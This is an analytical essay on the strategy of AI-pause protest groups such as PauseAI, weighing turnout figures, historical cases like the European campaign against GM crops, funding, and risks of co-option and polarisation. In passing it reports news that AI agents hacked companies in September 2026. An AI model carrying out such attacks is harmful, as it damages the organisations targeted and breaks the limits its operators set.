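The Resilience article cites a 2022 experiment by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who found that radical tactics by one group improved people's impressions of a more moderate group. Radical beliefs without radical tactics had no such effect. Eric Shuman and colleagues found that disruptive nonviolent protest was more effective than violence or conventional protest at persuading people who resisted change. These experiments measured opinion, so they would not detect a drawback that Elizabeth Tompkins found in her research, which is that radical flanks lead to more state repression.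 This repression reduces participation, though it doesn't necessarily make the campaign fail.

Disruption may also work better for issues that the public already knows and supports. Of the 120 academics surveyed for Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for such issues, including climate change. Disruption for a less familiar cause may gain attention but lose sympathy. Social Change Lab polled the British public around the time of a disruptive climate protest and found no loss of support for climate policies, but climate change was already a well-known issue.

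Apart from Tompkins's finding about repression, none of this research is very relevant to turnout. A few dozen people can block a road, and a movement's moderates could be helped or harmed long before anyone mobilises 3.5% of the population.

### The European campaign against genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won something close to a pause on a new technology without mass demonstrations. Activist groups were already raising safety concerns in the mid-1980s, when most Europeans knew little about genetic engineering, but governments did little until 1990. GM crops began arriving in Europe in 1996, at the height of public alarm over mad cow disease. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep a few months later. Mad cow disease and the cloning both made people more suspicious of industrial farming and genetic technology, although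 neither had anything to do with the safety of GM food.

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners also pressed supermarkets, and by spring 1999 all the major chains had removed GM ingredients from their products. That June, five member states refused to approve any new GM crops. This led to a de facto moratorium of several years, followed by strict rules. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

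The protests were small and theatrical. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The campaign doesn't seem to have held any demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. So a single-issue campaign can stop a profitable technology, at least regionally, without coming near the 3.5% threshold.

Protest's share of the credit is harder to determine. The campaigners benefited from a food scare they hadn't caused, and they had allies in government, including Green parties. Farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations joined them. This fits the finding by Bernardi and colleagues that protest works in combination with public concern. The campaign is also a single case, and people look to it for lessons because it succeeded.

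The comparison with AI is reasonable in several respects. GM crops were a new technology with powerful companies behind them. Sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto was worth more than $25 billion. Campaigners persuaded the public to worry before any disaster had clearly shown the danger. Small AI protests can also attract attention. One in May 2023, during a visit to University College London by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, got wide press coverage, partly because he had met the British prime minister the day before.

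But GM crops were easier to give up. They offered shoppers little beyond slightly lower costs, and supermarkets could switch to conventional ingredients. Many people use AI every day, and although a pause on training new models would let them keep the existing ones, they would lose the improvements they expect. Seed companies also depended on supermarkets to sell food made from their crops, and the supermarkets had to avoid alarming their customers. AI developers have no obvious equivalent. AI companies also have far more money for lobbying than the seed companies had.

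The most important difference is that each European government could keep GM crops out of its own fields, whatever other countries did. A few governments could also block approvals for the whole European Union. American farmers kept planting GM crops, but this did not defeat the purpose of the European bans. If Europe alone stopped training advanced AI models, American and Chinese companies could still build the systems that PauseAI fears, and Europeans would still face the consequences. The GM campaign is therefore evidence that a campaign does not need 3.5% of the population to win, but it offers little support for premise 4, that winning at home would produce a pause.

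## The AI protests so far and the dispute over strategy

No protest for an AI pause has come close to 3.5% of any country's population. The largest have drawn a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand.

### Turnout

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). One was Joseph Miller, now the group's director. By early 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

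On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on the harms AI already causes. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. Pull the Plug estimated 500. Miller considers even the lower figure uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. He thinks the two groups brought roughly equal numbers of people.

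PauseAI's march from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November was probably larger. Mills (2026) gives a figure of around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* but doesn't say who counted. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı mentions only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Hundreds also joined a London march on 5 December, which Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised to demand state controls on AI and data centres.

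Crowds in San Francisco have been no bigger, although several leading AI companies have offices there. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that dozens marched in March, and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports hundreds in July. A nationwide protest in October, covered in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), may have drawn more people in total than any London march, but even 10,000 people would be only 0.003% of Americans.

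The rule would require 2.4 million people in the UK, which is 2,400 times the highest estimate for November. PauseAI UK has described its protests as doubling in size roughly every seven months. At that rate, starting from 300 people in February 2026, they would reach 2.4 million in late 2033, after 13 doublings. Starting from 1,000 in November 2026 only brings the date forward to the middle of that year. Even the million marchers in Miller's second scenario wouldn't appear until the second half of 2032. Many campaigners fear that by then developers will have built the systems they want to prevent.

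Miller calls the seven-month figure very rough and doesn't offer it as a forecast. He says his main point is that protests are growing at an accelerating rate. Turnout also depends on how much work goes into organising. He attributes one unusually small protest, in February 2025, to having been busy with other things. The later counts are too vague to show whether the trend has continued. Doubling every seven months would have produced about 700 marchers by 21 November, so 1,000 would be ahead of the trend, while "hundreds" could be in line with it or well below it.

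### Could a crisis bring out a million people?

Miller's second scenario relies on an AI disaster as well as steady growth.

A commenter on the plan calculated that steady doubling would produce about 10,000 protesters by February 2029, which the commenter took as a possible date for AI that outperforms top human experts. A warning shot (a serious but survivable AI disaster) would then have to multiply the crowd by a hundred, to about a million. The commenter gave a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance of a suitable warning shot, and a 10% chance that the government would respond as hoped. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of all three.

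Miller replied that the last two probabilities are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He thought the chance of a warning shot was closer to 30% and called the chance of government action after one "fairly high", without giving a number. If that means 50%, the scenario's probability rises to 7.5%, which is 15 times the commenter's estimate. Both estimates come from multiplying guesses. As the commenter pointed out, they also leave out whether people would have marched without PauseAI and whether the UK could turn its commitment into a treaty.

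September 2026 was a mild test of the scenario. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Yet at most about 1,000 people marched two months later. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty new supporters came. In San Francisco, about two dozen people attended a rally on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

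So frightening news can quickly expand a mailing list without producing large protests. But an AI disaster that killed people might have a much stronger effect, and PauseAI UK had only two months to turn its new supporters into active volunteers.

Miller's first scenario requires far fewer people. It calls for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, counting anyone who gives five hours a month. That is about 0.014% of the British population, or around 15 people in each parliamentary constituency. In early 2026 PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events. Miller, who was raising money at the time, estimated a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, rising to about 50% if the group had ten staff. Growing a hundredfold would be hard for any volunteer organisation, but this plan doesn't depend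 on a disaster.

### PauseAI's case for an organised constituency

Da Rui and Fournes defend protest without claiming that any particular turnout guarantees success. They argue that politicians who accept the case for a pause don't act on it because no organised constituency would reward them. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

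Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians who are concerned about AI to fund managers. A manager who loses money when the whole market falls can keep her clients, but she may lose them all if she is the only one losing money. A politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do takes a similar risk, which is smaller if thousands of voters visibly share her concern.

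Protests are one way to make those voters visible. PauseAI borrows Charles Tilly's idea that a movement impresses politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. This idea fits the Belgian experiment, in which a march's size and unity each had a modest effect on politicians. A march can display all four qualities, but so can hundreds of constituents who write letters and request meetings.

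Da Rui and Fournes also expect a crisis to make politicians briefly willing to consider measures they previously thought impossible. They argue that a movement has to exist beforehand to take advantage of this. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who took part had more experience of organising and closer ties to other participants. Such ties take time to form, which may be why so few of September's new supporters marched in November.

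PauseAI doesn't claim that a constituency would be enough to bring about a pause. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for one: a public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan for enforcement, and the ability to turn a crisis into political action. They think PauseAI can help with the public mandate, political will and crisis response, and leave elite agreement and the enforcement plan mostly to experts and policy organisations.

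A constituency isn't always necessary either. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency, but argue that the incentives to continue are far stronger for AI. Readers discussing their case also raised a US executive ban on an AI model called Fable. PauseAI conceded that policymakers sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that a lasting international pause needs it because one president can quickly undo what another did alone. That is plausible, though a treaty can also lose public support after governments sign it.

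PauseAI's finances are precarious. It spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. Its leaders said then that they would run out of money in October, and later announced a donation that would last until about December. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and in early 2026 it had guaranteed funding only until the end of June. It was still organising marches in November, but a strategy of preparing for a crisis requires enough money to keep going until one happens.

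### Who would control a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects that people with cruder anti-AI politics would take over a popular movement. People angry about lost jobs, copyright or electricity bills far outnumber those who worry about superintelligence, and politicians could satisfy the larger group without making advanced AI any safer.

A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. At the February march, Fournes told the crowd "We do not agree on everything", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. He presented the marchers' shared demand to slow down as a strength. One participant who worries about extinction complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned it.

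An experiment by Social Change Lab helps explain the temptation to talk about issues other than extinction. In March 2026 the group ran a preregistered study of 3,467 British adults, and extinction was the least mobilising of the frames it tested. Warnings about extinction may still work sometimes. They were in the news when tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK in September, although the stories about hacking may have mattered more. But if other concerns recruit better, PauseAI faces a trade-off between attracting more people and attracting people who share its aims. Miller's approach is to present nearer risks, such as job losses and autonomous weapons, as a step towards concern about extinction.

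PauseAI answers Leicht partly by pointing to its rules for national groups, which have to accept a common mission and code of conduct. The global organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI also argues that a public movement against AI will emerge whatever it does, so the choice is between one that focuses on catastrophic risk and one that doesn't. The December march, with its demands about data centres, supports this second argument. The rules are less reassuring, because PauseAI can discipline its own branches but not the much larger public it hopes to mobilise.

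A related objection is that more skilled political actors would take over the movement's influence even if its members stayed loyal to the cause. One reader of PauseAI's case passed on the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it to restrain American railroads, but it may have helped them suppress competition. AI companies could similarly form a consortium, win an exemption for their own "safety research" and have the law stop everyone else.

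Da Rui replied that a clear demand, well-drafted policy and watchful members would make this harder. In an example from a member of PauseAI's Australian branch, one volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI, and a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could exploit them, as they had with greenwashing. Another reader argued that even a co-opted law might slow the race between companies and so be better than no law. That depends on the exemption, because a law that protected the leading developers from competition could make them richer and harder to regulate later. The wording of the law is probably the most useful safeguard, but PauseAI mostly leaves the drafting to other organisations.

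### Polarisation and credibility

Mass protest could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue, so that one party opposes a pause because its rivals support it. PauseAI tries to prevent this by avoiding party politics and choosing language that appeals across the political mainstream. But it can't control who else campaigns on the issue or which party's leaders adopt it.

Some people who work on AI policy fear that protesters will make them look like extremists too. PauseAI replies that movements need both outsiders who create pressure and insiders who draft policy. An employee of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, agreed that PauseAI could publicly challenge prominent sceptics in ways that organisations like CeSIA would find difficult. But the employee noted that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI,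 and wondered whether people who favour slowing down don't want to be associated with the group. The Institute also has far more money and better connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PauseAI's reputation.

Violence is the greatest danger to a movement's reputation. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a leading member had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack. Stop AI had always described itself as nonviolent, so a public commitment to nonviolence is not enough to prevent such a crisis. The crisis doesn't seem to have stopped other groups from growing, since London's largest AI protest up to that point took place three months later. An actual attack could have done much more harm to its victims and to the campaign. PauseAI says it would publicly dissociate itself from anyone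 who advocated violence, but the public may not distinguish between groups with such similar names and aims.

### Too little time and too many countries

Even a disciplined movement might grow too slowly. Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its current resources. He points to what it has done with very little money. But volunteers organising conferences and small marches cheaply is weak evidence of how fast a mass movement can grow, and PauseAI has never tried to build one with a large budget.

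PauseAI's geographic reach is a harder problem. The United States and China lead the development of advanced AI, but PauseAI's federation includes neither PauseAI US nor any organised group in Asia. One potential donor gave this as the main reason for not contributing. A director of PauseAI Australia answered that America's allies and China's trading partners can press both governments to negotiate. He originally put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%. Recent events had raised his estimate, but it was still well below 50%.

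Da Rui and Fournes hope that a government with enough standing will convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A British campaign could plausibly achieve that. But hosting a summit is a small commitment for a government, whereas a pause would require the United States and China to restrain an industry that both consider strategically important. PauseAI wants to expand in Asia, but protest is a much less promising way to influence the Chinese government than the British one.

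### What the campaigners have won

PauseAI UK's clearest achievement so far is an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians in August 2025, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its AI safety commitments. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A few months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but Google could have had other reasons. PauseAI UK's protests were still tiny at the time, so turnout can't explain the politicians' support.

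The group also helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. Miller believes three members of parliament used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed one of its amendments to a cybersecurity bill. The group has therefore gained some access to politicians, but only to a small number. An earlier film screening in Parliament attracted only two members of parliament, one lord and a few staff.

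The February marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, and by September some had publicly supported slowing AI development. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing the four companies over this support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety.

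A few hundred marchers are unlikely to have been the main cause. The hacking incidents and the warnings from AI researchers were much bigger news. On the day of a PauseAI protest in September, Louise Haigh, Britain's first secretary of state, said the government needed to heed the warnings of those developing the technology, but the protest is unlikely to have been the main cause of her statement either. Protesters may have helped make support for a slowdown seem respectable, but nobody has measured that effect. A company also gives up less by supporting a slowdown than by stopping work on its next model.

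The largest victories against the AI industry have come from American voters who were mostly concerned about something other than AI. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution.

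These campaigns did not need mass marches, because a ballot measure lets residents impose a decision directly. They are evidence for PauseAI's view that voters whom politicians can count matter more than crowd size. They are also evidence for Leicht's worry, since the voters' complaints had little to do with catastrophic risk. A company that loses a vote in one town can build its data centre in another, and residents who have protected their water supply have no particular reason to campaign for an international treaty.
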